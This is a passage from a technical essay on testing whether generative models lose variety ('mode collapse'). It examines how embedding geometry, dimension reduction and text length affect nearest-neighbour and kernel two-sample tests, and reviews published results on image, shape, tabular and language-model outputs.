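| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 4,096 | 115 | 0.415 | 0.63 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 122 | 0.696 | 0.65 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 384 | 142 | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| all-mpnet-base | 768 | 170 | 0.016 | 0.77 |

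The two encoders with 4,096 coordinates have smaller effective dimensions than MiniLM, which has only 384 coordinates, so more coordinates do not mean a larger effective dimension. With text, the advantage of high dimension for detecting narrowness therefore stops somewhere between 100 and 200 dimensions, and an encoder like GPT-2 has almost none of it. Parupudi's data are short sentences from seven data sets, so stories written for one prompt would probably have a smaller $D$.

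Random pairs can have a high cosine because all the vectors share a large common component. That component cancels when we subtract one vector from another, so a high cosine is less of a problem than it seems. E5-large has a mean cosine of 0.696 but spreads its variance over more than 100 directions. GPT-2 is a poor choice because a single coordinate holds 41 percent of its variance.

### Unit length and reduced spread

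Researchers usually scale text embeddings to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors is then $2-2\cos$, where $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, so the nearest neighbour by distance is also the one with the highest cosine similarity. All the points lie on a sphere, so a sample can lose spread only by covering a narrower range of directions.

The total variance of a sample of unit vectors is $1-\|\mu\|^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean vector. If the model's embeddings have less total variance than the human ones, their mean vector must be longer, so the two means must differ. A difference in total variance with no shift in the mean, like the one in many of the simulations, is therefore impossible for unit vectors.

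The shift does not necessarily hide the narrowing. Earlier, reference points were closer to generated points than to one another when $v^2<s^2-t^2$, where $v^2$ is the squared shift and $s^2$ and $t^2$ are the two variances. For unit vectors with human mean $\mu_F$ and model mean $\mu_G$, this reduces to

$$\mu_F\cdot\mu_G>\|\mu_F\|^2.$$

The left side is the average cosine between a human and a model text, and the right side is the average cosine between two human texts. If the left side is larger, we should expect a negative $Z_d$. If it is smaller, both within-sample counts tend to rise, even if the model's texts are very alike. Both sides are averages over the whole sample, so when the texts form clusters, they are only a guide to which texts are nearest neighbours.

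Published comparisons suggest that narrowing and shift often occur together. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) found that model texts were closer to each other than human texts were to each other, and that human and model texts were relatively far apart. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) embedded solutions to mathematics problems with two current encoders. The distance from a model's solution to its nearest neighbour was 0.65 times the human figure with one encoder and 0.71 times with the other. A second comparison gave ratios of 0.85 and 0.91. Neighbour distances shrink as a sample grows, so these ratios are hard to interpret unless the samples are the same size.

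### Can dimension reduction restore power?

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest, so it can help a great deal when the collapse lies in the directions it keeps. In the earlier example of two equally common modes three standard deviations apart, the direction that separates the modes has a variance of 3.25 and the others have a variance of 1. With enough data, PCA keeps that direction and removes most of the irrelevant coordinates that made the missing mode hard to detect.

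PCA may drop the direction that distinguishes a rare kind of text, because a rare mode adds little variance. A mode with a share $\pi$ of the texts, at a distance $\delta$ from the rest, adds $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$ to the variance. That is $0.25\,\delta^2$ for a mode containing half the texts and about $0.02\,\delta^2$ for one containing 2 percent.

Loganathan, Anand and Arivazhagan (2026), in *Geometric Structure Predicts Per-Example Neighborhood Loss Under PCA Truncation*, measured how many of a sentence's ten nearest neighbours survive PCA. For MiniLM, an average of 72 percent survived when PCA kept 256 of the 384 dimensions, and 38 percent when it kept 32. Sentences in sparse regions lost more neighbours, mainly because less of their vector lay in the directions that PCA kept and because their neighbours were less distinct from other sentences. Losing a neighbour does no harm if another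 text of the same kind replaces it, but a rare kind of text has few replacements.

Good benchmark scores after compression are little reassurance, because retrieval, the task most like building a nearest-neighbour graph, can get worse while scores on other tasks stay high. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that gte-Qwen2 could still classify texts well with only eight coordinates, but its retrieval performance fell steadily as they removed coordinates. Ponel, Polignano and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization*, likewise found retrieval far more sensitive to compression than any other type of task.

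Random projection replaces the coordinates with $p$ random combinations of them. This preserves squared distances on average but adds noise, and the effective dimension falls to about

$$\frac{1}{1/D+1/p}.$$

Projecting MiniLM's embeddings to 50 dimensions would reduce $D$ from 142 to about 37 and the gap in the table from 0.70 to 0.36. Random projection therefore reduces computation but also reduces the edge-count test's power. It is more useful for Hotelling's $T^2$, a comparison of means that requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when there are more coordinates than data points. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) notes that the result can depend on which projection the researcher draws, and combines the p-values from several projections.

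Whitening rescales the principal directions to have equal variance. This raises the effective dimension to the number of directions, which should make a uniform loss of spread much easier to detect. But it also shrinks the directions that separate common modes. In the two-mode example, the separation falls from 3 standard deviations to $3/\sqrt{3.25}\approx1.7$, so a missing mode becomes harder to find.

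Whitening with the sample's own covariance matrix can also fail completely. If the number of pooled texts is at most one more than the number of coordinates, it generally puts every pair of points at the same distance. A researcher with 1,000 texts and 1,024 coordinates would get a graph whose edges depend only on rounding errors and how ties are broken. To avoid this, the researcher can estimate the covariance from a much larger separate collection, or first use PCA to reduce the data to far fewer dimensions than there are texts.

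A milder correction removes only the few strongest directions. In Parupudi's study, removing ten of them from the most crowded encoders raised the correlation between cosine similarity and the data sets' similarity labels from 0.32 to 0.42. On well-spread encoders, the correction lowered the correlation slightly because their strongest directions carry meaning.

Centring the embeddings and then rescaling them to unit length is riskier. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed an experiment in which some people received a story idea from an AI system before writing. Under all three encoders they tried, the stories written with an AI idea were more alike than the others before centring and rescaling, but appeared less alike afterwards. The stories written with an AI idea lay closer to the overall mean, so their centred vectors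 were short, and rescaling these vectors to unit length magnified the small differences between them. The same step could remove or reverse a negative $Z_d$. Centring alone is harmless because it leaves every distance unchanged.

A permutation test remains valid if any of these steps is fitted to the pooled sample, but fitting PCA or whitening to the human sample alone uses the labels and can make the test invalid. For most comparisons, the best starting point seems to be a sentence encoder whose embeddings are well spread, with all coordinates kept.

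### Rejection without a loss of variety

Human and model texts are easy to tell apart, so a two-sample test may reject with a large sample even if the model's output is as varied as people's. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026), a logistic regression distinguished human from generated texts with 93.4 percent accuracy. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) separated the two with a linear classifier on the internal states of Llama-3-8B. The classifier worked almost equally well after PCA reduced the 4,096 coordinates to 100, so dimension reduction does not necessarily remove the difference in style.

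*Beating the Style Detector* (2026) used a style encoder and tested its classifiers on authors who were not in the training data. A classifier trained on text from Claude Opus and tested on text from GPT had an AUC of 0.913, and the reverse gave 0.888. The AUC is the probability that a random model text scores as more machine-like than a random human text. If human and model scores are normally distributed with equal variance, these values correspond to a difference in means of 1.7 to 1.9 standard deviations. Chen's simulation in 100 dimensions implies the generalised test would detect a shift of about that size almost every time with 1,000 points.

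A semantic encoder should reduce this shift but won't eliminate it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used MiniLM embeddings to compare people's revisions of their own essays with revisions by three language models. The human revisions moved the essays slightly and in various directions, while the model revisions moved them farther and in a common direction. In *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025), tests found a significant difference in most comparisons of human and model text, but usually not when comparing two sets of model text.

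If a model writes longer texts than people do, some encoders could produce a negative $Z_d$, which looks like mode collapse, without any loss of variety. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths, so that the authors and topics stayed the same. As the length increased from 10 to 150 words, the average cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the encoder BGE and from 0.904 to 0.968 with DeBERTa, which has no similarity training. This means that total variance fell by 29 percent for BGE and by two thirds for DeBERTa. With mpnet, the average cosine stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

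Equal word counts may not fully solve this. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) finds that the embeddings of long texts crowd together mainly when each text mixes several meanings. Rambling human stories and focused model stories of the same length could therefore tend to fall in different parts of the embedding space.

The encoder may also favour model text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, gave search encoders human and model versions of the same documents. Training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries, consistently shifted the rankings towards the model versions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) attributes such a preference to surface features that happen to predict relevance in the training data. Both papers study matching queries with documents, not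 stories with stories. But if the same preference affected a pooled graph, model texts would be nearest neighbours too often, which is also what a negative $Z_d$ measures.

### A design with controls

The first step is to make the two samples as similar as possible in everything except their source. People and the model should answer the same prompts, in the same numbers, and labels should be shuffled only within each prompt. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, matched topic and genre more closely by giving models the first 500 words of a human text to continue, then comparing the result with the real continuation. Researchers can also remove formatting and cut the longer text in each matched pair to the length of the shorter one.

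To check that length no longer matters, the researcher can adapt Liu and Shu's placebo by drawing two samples of human texts, one with the lengths of the human sample and one with the lengths of the model sample. If the test rejects at a rate above its level, a difference in length alone can cause a rejection.

The second step is to divide the human authors at random into two groups and run the whole procedure on their texts, with the same encoder, $k$ and sample sizes as in the main comparison. Over many random splits, the test's rejection rate should be close to its level. The split has to be by author, because texts by the same person in both groups would add cross-edges and make the samples look too well mixed.

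A random split shows what happens when there is no difference. Comparing two groups of people, such as writers from two forums, also helps by showing how large an ordinary human difference is. Milička and colleagues found that even the two parts of the same human texts differed significantly in style, so they scaled each model's deviation by the variation between those parts. If a model differs from one group of people no more than another group does, the difference is not clear evidence of collapse, however small the p-value.

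The third step is to simulate a collapse of known size. The researcher takes a held-out human sample, removes all texts of certain kinds, and replaces them with fresh human texts of the remaining kinds to keep the sample size the same. Reusing texts already in the sample would not work, because the copies would be each other's nearest neighbours. The researcher repeats this procedure, and the share of repetitions in which the test rejects estimates its power against that collapse for the sample size and encoder actually used, without requiring asymptotic theory.

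The labels for the removed kinds should come from outside the encoder, for example from genre tags. Clusters found in the embedding space are well separated there by construction, so removing them would exaggerate the test's power. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful template. It uses collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that vary in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences are spread over them, and how closely the topics are related. About 18 percent of the sentences checked were not really about their labelled topic. Changing the encoder also changed how well some diversity measures tracked the planted differences, which is a good reason to repeat the experiment for each encoder.

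Testing narrowness within each genre requires a separate experiment. For instance, the researcher could keep every genre but only the half of its stories closest to the genre's average, as measured with a different encoder.

These experiments use only human texts, so they leave out the difference in style between human and model writing. An experiment can include it by having the model rewrite held-out human stories while keeping their plots. The rewritten stories have the model's style but keep most of the human variety in content. This control is imperfect because, as the essay revisions suggest, rewriting can also shift the content of different stories in the same direction.

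### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A researcher has 500 human stories by different authors and 500 independent model stories, all for one prompt and of equal length. The researcher also holds out 500 stories by other authors. With $k=5$, each graph has 5,000 edges, and each within-sample count should be about 1,249 if the distributions are equal. For simplicity, suppose the standard deviation in every comparison is 42 for the sum of the two counts and 79 for their difference. The p-values come from the generalised test with 9,999 shuffles.

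| First sample | Second sample | Within first | Within second | $Z_w$ | $Z_d$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Held-out human | 1,262 | 1,240 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Human | Held-out human, rewritten by the model | 1,452 | 1,484 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 0.0001 |
| Human | Model | 1,390 | 1,610 | 12.0 | −2.8 | 0.0001 |
| Held-out human, rewritten by the model | Model | 1,190 | 1,460 | 3.6 | −3.4 | 0.0001 |

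The p-value is the same in the last three rows, although the second row involves little or no loss of variety in content. Rewriting human stories in the model's style alone raises $Z_w$ to 10.4, so style accounts for most of the 12.0 in the main comparison.

The difference component, $Z_d$, is more informative. It is close to zero for the rewritten stories, which suggests that neither the model's style nor an encoder preference for model text makes it negative. For the model's own stories it is −2.8. When the rewritten human stories are compared with the model's stories, so that both samples share the model's style, it is −3.4. The count within the rewritten stories then falls below 1,249 and the count within the model's stories rises well above it, as expected when one sample is narrower in many directions. If rewriting also made the human stories more alike, this comparison probably understates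 the difference.

Suppose the researcher then removes genres from the held-out human sample and compares it with the first human sample. The test rejects in 20 percent of repetitions when the missing genres make up 10 percent of the stories, 77 percent when they make up 20 percent, and almost always at 40 percent. If the test had not rejected in the main comparison, the researcher could have ruled out a loss of 40 percent with some confidence, but not a loss of 10 percent.

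These power figures don't carry over directly to the last row of the table, where the stories are in the model's style. To test whether missing genres could explain the $Z_w$ of 3.6, the researcher would have to remove genres from one of two rewritten human samples and see how large a loss produces a similar value. Narrowness within genres could also account for part of the 3.6, so the researcher should also check which genres the model's stories belong to.

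## What have nearest-neighbour tests found on real generative models?

No published study appears to have used that full design, with matched prompts, a split of the human authors and a simulated collapse. Researchers have run nearest-neighbour tests mainly on images, 3D shapes and tabular data, usually to rank models or to look for copied training data. The tests have found large differences between real and generated data, but few results separate a loss of variety from other differences.

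### Early tests on images

In 2016, Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested DCGANs, an early kind of generative adversarial network (GAN), on photographs of bedrooms and faces. They varied the networks' size and trained them for 1 to 200 passes through the data. They evaluated each model on 10,000 held-out examples, using a neural network, a nearest-neighbour classifier and the MMD.

On raw pixels, every test separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the images looked, because the models left faint checkerboard patterns in their output. These patterns have nothing to do with mode collapse, so a model that produced every kind of bedroom in the right proportions would have scored just as badly if it left the same patterns.

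Lopez-Paz and Oquab then replaced the pixels with features from ResNet-34, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. The scores now differed enough between models to rank them, though Lopez-Paz and Oquab concede that the rankings are hard to evaluate objectively. The p-values would have been little help in ranking the models, because with 10,000 test images an accuracy of 50.8 percent is enough to reject at the 0.05 level, and every model was far from perfect.

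### Simulating collapse with real photographs

In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu and colleagues simulated failures using only real images, so they knew what was wrong with each sample. They took two separate sets of 2,000 photographs and used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points, to divide the training images into 50 clusters. They simulated missing modes by removing whole clusters from the second set and refilling it with images from the remaining clusters. For narrow modes, they replaced every image in a cluster with the cluster's centre.

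On ResNet-34 features, the leave-one-out accuracy of the nearest-neighbour classifier rose in both experiments, as it should. So did the MMD and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of the features. The Inception Score, then probably the most popular measure, barely changed even when almost all the clusters were missing. It depends only on how an image classifier labels the generated images, and involves no comparison with real ones.

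The collapse in the narrow-mode experiment was easy to detect, however. A cluster contains 40 of the 2,000 images on average, and after the replacement those 40 are identical, so they are each other's nearest neighbours. Collapsing ten of the 50 clusters raises the accuracy on the altered set from 50 to about 60 percent even if nothing else changes. The experiment shows that the test can detect repeated outputs, but it doesn't show whether the test can detect faces that vary somewhat less than they should.

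The nearest-neighbour test worked less well with pixel distances than with feature distances. With pixels, as more clusters collapsed, accuracy rose on the altered set but fell on the intact set, because a cluster's centre is closer to its members than they are to one another. Overall accuracy still rose, but the fall on the intact set made the increase smaller. Pixel distances also changed when Xu and colleagues shifted images by up to four pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees, even though this does not change what the images show. Feature distances hardly changed. Features from a ResNet-34 with random weights made the test less sensitive, so the encoder's training matters too.

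### Were the image models collapsed?

Xu and colleagues also compared 2,000 held-out photographs with 2,000 images from each of four kinds of GAN, again on ResNet-34 features. The first three columns of numbers are theirs. The last column, derived from the identity for $R_1-R_2$, is the number of edges, out of 4,000, that point to generated images. The first row uses a second set of real photographs instead of generated images.

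| Second sample | Accuracy, total | Accuracy, real images | Accuracy, generated images | Edges arriving at second sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.499 | 0.495 | 0.503 | 2,016 |
| DCGAN | 0.825 | 0.759 | 0.892 | 2,266 |
| WGAN | 0.920 | 0.880 | 0.961 | 2,162 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.812 | 0.765 | 0.860 | 2,190 |
| LSGAN | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.938 | 2,268 |

Xu and colleagues treat low accuracy on real images together with high accuracy on generated ones as the sign of collapse, and conclude that collapse is common among GANs. Accuracy is lower on real images than on generated ones in every row, but it is still far above 50 percent, so most real images have another real image as their nearest neighbour. The strict version of the pattern, with most real images closest to a generated one, appeared only for DCGAN in pixel space, where distances mean little.

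The last column is better evidence. The standard deviation of $R_1-R_2$ is about 32 if the number of edges arriving at each image has a variance of 1, and about 71 if hubs raise that variance to 5. Even WGAN's excess of 162 edges is 2.3 times the larger figure, so the difference component $Z_d$ would probably be significantly negative for all four models. This suggests that the generated images were less varied than the real ones, unless ResNet-34 places them near the centre of the data for some other reason, such as a lack of fine detail.

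Most of the separation is more likely to come from visible flaws in the images than from missing modes. DCGAN's total is about 33 standard deviations above its expected value, and missing modes alone could explain that only if the model lacked about 79 percent of the reference distribution.

We also can't use the gap between the two accuracies to rank the models, because it must shrink when both approach 1, as they do for WGAN. Accuracy on real images is 0.759 for DCGAN and 0.765 for WGAN-GP. This difference of 12 images out of 2,000 could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' suggestion that DCGAN captures modes better.

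### Adding a third sample

If the reference sample is the training set, the effects of copying and collapse on the test's accuracy can cancel out. Suppose half of the training images are cats and half are dogs. The model generates an exact copy of each cat, but its dogs are all nearly identical and unlike any real dog. With $k=1$, every cat's nearest neighbour is in the other sample and every dog's is in its own, so the accuracy is exactly 50 percent, the same as for a perfect model.

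Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, deal with copying by using three samples: the training set, $h$ held-out points from the same source, and $n$ generated points. For each held-out and generated point, they measure the distance to the closest training point. $U$ is the number of pairs, out of $nh$, in which the generated point is farther from the training set than the held-out one. If the model's distribution is the true one, $U$ averages $nh/2$, and

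$$Z_U=\frac{U-nh/2}{\sqrt{nh(n+h+1)/12}}$$

is approximately standard normal. They interpret a large negative $Z_U$ as copying and a large positive one as underfitting, which means that the model's outputs are too far from the training data.

A model can copy in one region and underfit in another, and the two effects can cancel in this score as well. Meehan and colleagues therefore divide the space into cells with k-means and compute $Z_U$ in each. One model of handwritten digits scored −8.54 in one cell and +3.30 in another. Their summary statistic $C_T$ averages the cell scores, weighted by each cell's share of the held-out points. Opposite scores can still offset each other in this average (with equal weights, these two give −2.62), so the individual cell scores are worth inspecting.

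Meehan and colleagues tested the method on a kernel density estimate, which returns training points almost unchanged when its bandwidth is tiny. On simple two-dimensional data, the nearest-neighbour accuracy responded to this copying, while the Fréchet distance and two other measures did not. The accuracy failed on handwritten digits. Because it requires samples of equal size, they compared 10,000 generated digits with only 10,000 of the 50,000 training digits, which left out four fifths of the originals. The models that copied most then had the scores closest to 50 percent. $C_T$ could use the whole training set and responded strongly to the copying, though it also indicated slight overfitting in the best-fitting model.

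Meehan and colleagues' largest experiment tested BigGAN, a leading image model of the time, on images of coffee, soap bubbles and schooners. For each category, they used 1,300 training images, 50 held-out images and 2,000 generated images, and represented each image by 64 principal components of an image network's features. BigGAN has a truncation setting that improves image quality but reduces variety. $C_T$ stayed well below zero until the setting allowed almost full variety, and they concluded that the model puts too much probability near its training images.

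That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Fifty held-out images allowed only three cells per class, and the cells the paper presents as copied, for coffee and soap bubbles, scored −1.46 and −1.00, neither of which is significant on its own. The nearest-neighbour accuracy hardly changed with the truncation setting, and on the training images it stayed around 50 percent. This is discouraging for detecting collapse, since truncation is known to reduce variety. The reduced variety may have lowered the accuracy on real images while flaws in the generated images raised it.

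### Narrow models that look like copiers

A narrow model can also produce a negative $Z_U$ without copying anything. If its outputs cluster where the data are dense, they lie closer to every real point, including points that were not in its training set. Majhi and Bagchi (2026) demonstrate this in *The Null Is the Hard Part* with 200 training and 200 held-out points from a standard normal distribution in ten dimensions. They compare $Z_U$ with a swap test, which reshuffles the training and held-out labels of the real points.

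| Generated sample | $Z_U$ | p-value of the swap test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, training set never seen | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.3, training set never seen | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| One fifth copied from the training set | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The narrow model appears to copy more than the model that actually copies. The swap test avoids this mistake because a narrow model's samples are just as close to held-out points as to training points. BigGAN's negative scores could therefore reflect narrowness rather than copying, especially since they occurred when truncation was reducing the variety of its samples.

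$Z_U$ with its usual normal threshold also gave false alarms on trained image models, flagging ten of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. A swap test on the number of near-duplicates flagged none of the 24 and detected all four generators that copied on a large scale.

In an older study, Xu and colleagues found overfitting in GANs trained on ten images, but not in those trained on 2,000 or about 180,000. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, memorise small training sets more readily. Majhi and Bagchi trained small diffusion models on CIFAR-10 photographs and checked 500 outputs for each training set size. They found 483 copies with 100 training images, 103 with 500, and two with 1,000.

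*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) uses only the global form of $Z_U$, in which copying and underfitting can offset each other and narrowness can look like copying. *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026) compares each generated sample's distance to its nearest training point with its distance to its nearest held-out point, and controls for the sizes of the two sets. Narrowness should affect both distances equally, so this comparison is safer for finding copies but cannot detect collapse.

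$Z_U$ could be useful for detecting collapse for the same reason that it is weak as a test for copying. A researcher could replace the training and held-out sets with two independent human samples. A strongly negative $Z_U$ would then mean that the model's texts lie closer to the first human sample than other human texts do, as expected from a narrow model. A consistent difference in style from human writing would raise the score, so a score near zero would not rule out narrowness.

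### Shapes and tables

The nearest-neighbour test is now a standard measure for models that generate three-dimensional shapes as point clouds, and researchers call its leave-one-out accuracy 1-NNA. *Rethinking Metrics and Diffusion Architecture for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2025) explains that Yang and colleagues introduced it to this field to overcome the limitations of two older measures, one of which counts the real shapes that are the closest match to at least one generated shape. Papers report 1-NNA as a score, where closer to 50 percent is better, rather than as a test with a p-value.

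Scores for older GANs in *Hierarchical Flow Matching for 3D Point Cloud Generation* (2026) show how much the choice of distance matters. On cars, one model scores 66.5 percent with the Chamfer distance, which matches each point of one shape to the nearest point of the other, and 88.8 percent with the earth mover's distance, which pairs the points one to one. *3D Shape Generation* (2025), a survey, lists sensitivity to both diversity and quality as an advantage of 1-NNA. A poor score could therefore come from low diversity or low quality, so these results are evidence that generated and real shapes differ, but not specifically of mode collapse.

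Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy is used to evaluate synthetic tables, such as artificial patient records. It is the average of the share of real records that are closer to another real record than to any synthetic one and the share of synthetic records that are closer to another synthetic record than to any real one. When the two samples are the same size, this average equals the leave-one-out accuracy for $k=1$. Tugnoli and De Lorenzo (2026), in *Improving TabPFN's Synthetic Data Generation by Integrating Causal Structure*, interpret values near 0.5 as meaning that real and synthetic records are hard to distinguish, and lower values as meaning that the synthetic records are unusually close to the real ones.

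The first of these interpretations can fail badly when the model has collapsed. As with the cross-edge count, a low share for real records and a high share for synthetic ones can average to 0.5, which looks like a perfect result, so reporting both shares is safer.

*Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes a related measure, privacy loss, which is the adversarial accuracy on held-out records minus the accuracy on training records. A model that overfits has an accuracy near 0 on training records and around 0.5 on held-out ones, so its privacy loss is about 0.5. A narrow model that copies nothing should have about the same accuracy on both sets, so its privacy loss should be close to zero, the same as for a good model.

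### Simulated survey answers

Researchers increasingly ask language models to answer questionnaires in place of people. Nobody seems to have published an edge-count test comparing such answters with human ones, but there is evidence from other methods. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) trained a simple classifier to separate simulated from human respondents. It succeeded for every model, with a median AUC of 0.99. This result shows only that the two groups differ, but the simulated respondents also used a narrower part of the response scale, which is direct evidence of reduced spread.

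A model can match human averages and still get the distribution wrong. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, simulated a 2010 experiment on instant noodle purchases in Korea whose data had never been public. Some models reproduced the human averages well. But for the number of packs bought, every model was further from the human distributions than a baseline that used the same pooled human answers for every experimental condition. A distribution can be wrong in ways other than collapse, so this result does not establish collapse either.

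*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares answers to an open question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The average cosine similarity was 0.535 among the language-model answers and 0.347 among the human ones, which would usually be taken as a sign of mode collapse. But the model answers covered a median of four themes each, against one for the human answers, and the researchers describe them as expressing more themes in more similar ways. The model answers were also longer, with a median of 31 words against 12, and length alone can raise cosine similarity with some encoders. An edge-count test on these embeddings might well find the model answers less varied, but it could not separate the effect of repetitive wording from that of length.

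### Language-model text against a human reference

One study, *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026), has run a nearest-neighbour test on language-model text with a human reference sample. It took abstracts written by people and by GPT-4, a 2023 model, from a benchmark for detecting machine-written text, and embedded them with the encoder multilingual-e5-large. The test statistic, $R_1$, is the number of edges within the reference sample, and the test rejects when $R_1$ is unusually high.

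The test rarely missed the difference once the samples were moderately large, and most of the other tests in the comparison did about as well. With the normal approximation, the false alarm rate on these embeddings differed from its nominal level, but shuffling the labels corrected it. Hubs may be part of the reason, because they affect the variance of $R_1$ even when the two samples are the same size.

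This experiment shows that GPT-4's abstracts differ from human ones, but not that they are less varied. The test could easily miss a model that varies too little, because in high dimension a narrower generated sample lowers $R_1$. The paper's simulations, which used 250 points per sample in up to 2,500 dimensions, do not reveal this weakness because they changed the spread only by making the generated sample wider. That raises $R_1$, and the new test had the highest power of those compared. The classical count of within-sample edges lost almost all its power, as expected when the two within-sample counts cancel out. Reporting $R_2$ for the GPT-4 abstracts as well would have shown whether they were less varied.

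Zakharov and colleagues also used the statistic to detect hallucinations, answers that the source material does not support. They compared a model's internal representations of the words in a prompt with those of the words in its response. Across three data sets and two models, the statistic's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.78, and the classical count did almost as well. Because successive words depend on one another, the statistic works here as a score but not as a valid test. The comparison also does not show whether a model's outputs are varied.

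*Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* instead compares how texts group together. It compares the gap between human texts and their GPT paraphrases with the gap between those paraphrases and a second round of paraphrases. A paraphrase keeps the content of its original, so this design cannot show whether a model would miss some kinds of text when it chooses its own content.

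The result closest to the edge pattern of collapse comes from D K and Hatzel's story comparisons, which did not use a graph. Human stories were usually closer to a model's story than to another human story, while most models' stories were closer to other stories by the same model. This is what one would expect from narrow models in high dimension. Negative prompting and higher temperatures, two common ways to make a model's output more varied, helped little.

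## Do other tests and diversity measures detect collapse better?

Rejecting $F=G$ is seldom difficult with text, since a model's style alone can cause a rejection. A better method would have to distinguish a loss of variety from other differences, or detect a particular collapse with fewer texts. Several alternatives do one of these for some forms of collapse.

### Kernel, energy and classifier tests

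Let $\kappa$ be the kernel of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), meaning its measure of similarity between two points. For independent reference points $X,X'$ and independent generated points $Y,Y'$, the squared MMD is

$$\mathrm E\,\kappa(X,X')+\mathrm E\,\kappa(Y,Y')-2\,\mathrm E\,\kappa(X,Y).$$

The energy distance has the same form, with distances instead of similarities and the signs reversed:

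$$2\,\mathrm E\|X-Y\|-\mathrm E\|X-X'\|-\mathrm E\|Y-Y'\|.$$

The two tests belong to one family and differ only in how they measure distance, as *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* (2025) explains. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal, so the test can detect any difference given enough data. However, Kanekar points out that under the null hypothesis, the limiting distribution of either statistic can depend on the unknown data distribution. Researchers therefore usually reshuffle the labels, which gives a valid p-value at any sample size. *Computationally efficient permutation tests for the multivariate two-sample problem* (2024) notes that the faster versions of the MMD have lower power.

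Like the cross-edge count, the MMD tends to miss differences in spread. Song and Chen (2020), in *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, drew 50 points per sample in 50 dimensions. The MMD test detected a shift in 91 percent of simulations, but a 10 percent difference in variance in only 7 percent. To fix this, they keep the two within-sample averages separate, as Chen and Friedman did for edges, and the resulting statistic again splits into a weighted part and a difference part.

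The table gives the power of four tests in their simulations with 50 normally distributed points per sample. The edge-count test uses five successive spanning trees.

| Test | Shift, $d=100$ | Shift, $d=1{,}000$ | Spread, $d=100$ | Spread, $d=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, bootstrap threshold | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Generalised kernel test | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Trained classifier | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
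| Generalised edge-count test | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.71 |

Song and Chen chose the size of the difference separately for each dimension, so the columns can't show how power changes with $d$. The first row also understates the MMD's power in 1,000 dimensions, where the bootstrap threshold was so strict that the test never rejected when the distributions were equal. A closely related test with a better threshold detected the same shift in about 90 percent of simulations.

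The generalised kernel test beat the generalised edge-count test in all four columns, probably because it uses every distance, not just the shortest. The sign of its difference part also shows which sample is narrower. It looks like the better choice for detecting a broad loss of spread.

The classifier hardly ever detected the difference in spread. A classifier that classifies a point by its neighbours would tend to assign nearly every point to the narrower sample, so it would be right about half the time. One that could use a point's distance from the centre would do much better. The main advantage of a trained classifier is that it can learn which coordinates matter, whereas a nearest-neighbour graph uses a fixed distance. With text, though, the classifier would mostly learn the model's style, and its accuracy does not show which sample varies less.

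The broadest comparison is *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Quantifying the Similarity of Numeric Datasets* (Stolte, Rahnenführer and Bommert, 2026), which covers 36 methods on data with up to 50 variables and 1,000 pooled points. No method was best at everything. Tests that average distances, such as the energy distance, were best at detecting shifts. Graph tests with several edges per point, including the nearest-neighbour test with $k=5$, were best at detecting differences in correlation. Averaged over all scenarios, a generalisation of the energy distance came first, and the edge-count test that takes the larger of $Z_w$ and $|Z_d|$ came second.

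Stolte and colleagues left out mixtures of several clusters to save computing time, and Song and Chen's main simulations also lack them, so neither comparison covers missing modes, where a nearest-neighbour graph should do relatively well. A kernel whose bandwidth is close to the typical distance between points blurs the differences between small neighbourhoods. Combining several bandwidths may help. In simulations in *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023), a test that did this had more power than single-kernel tests and the spanning-tree test. The ranking of tests can also change with the type of difference between the samples. Yan and Zhang report one high-dimensional example in which the MMD does better than the generalised edge-count test and another in which it does worse.

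### Kernel tests and MAUVE on text

A kernel test can work on text without an encoder. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests whether companies that host open-weight models serve the original model or an altered one. Its kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token (a word or word fragment). Completions of different prompts get a similarity of zero, so the test only compares answers to the same prompt.

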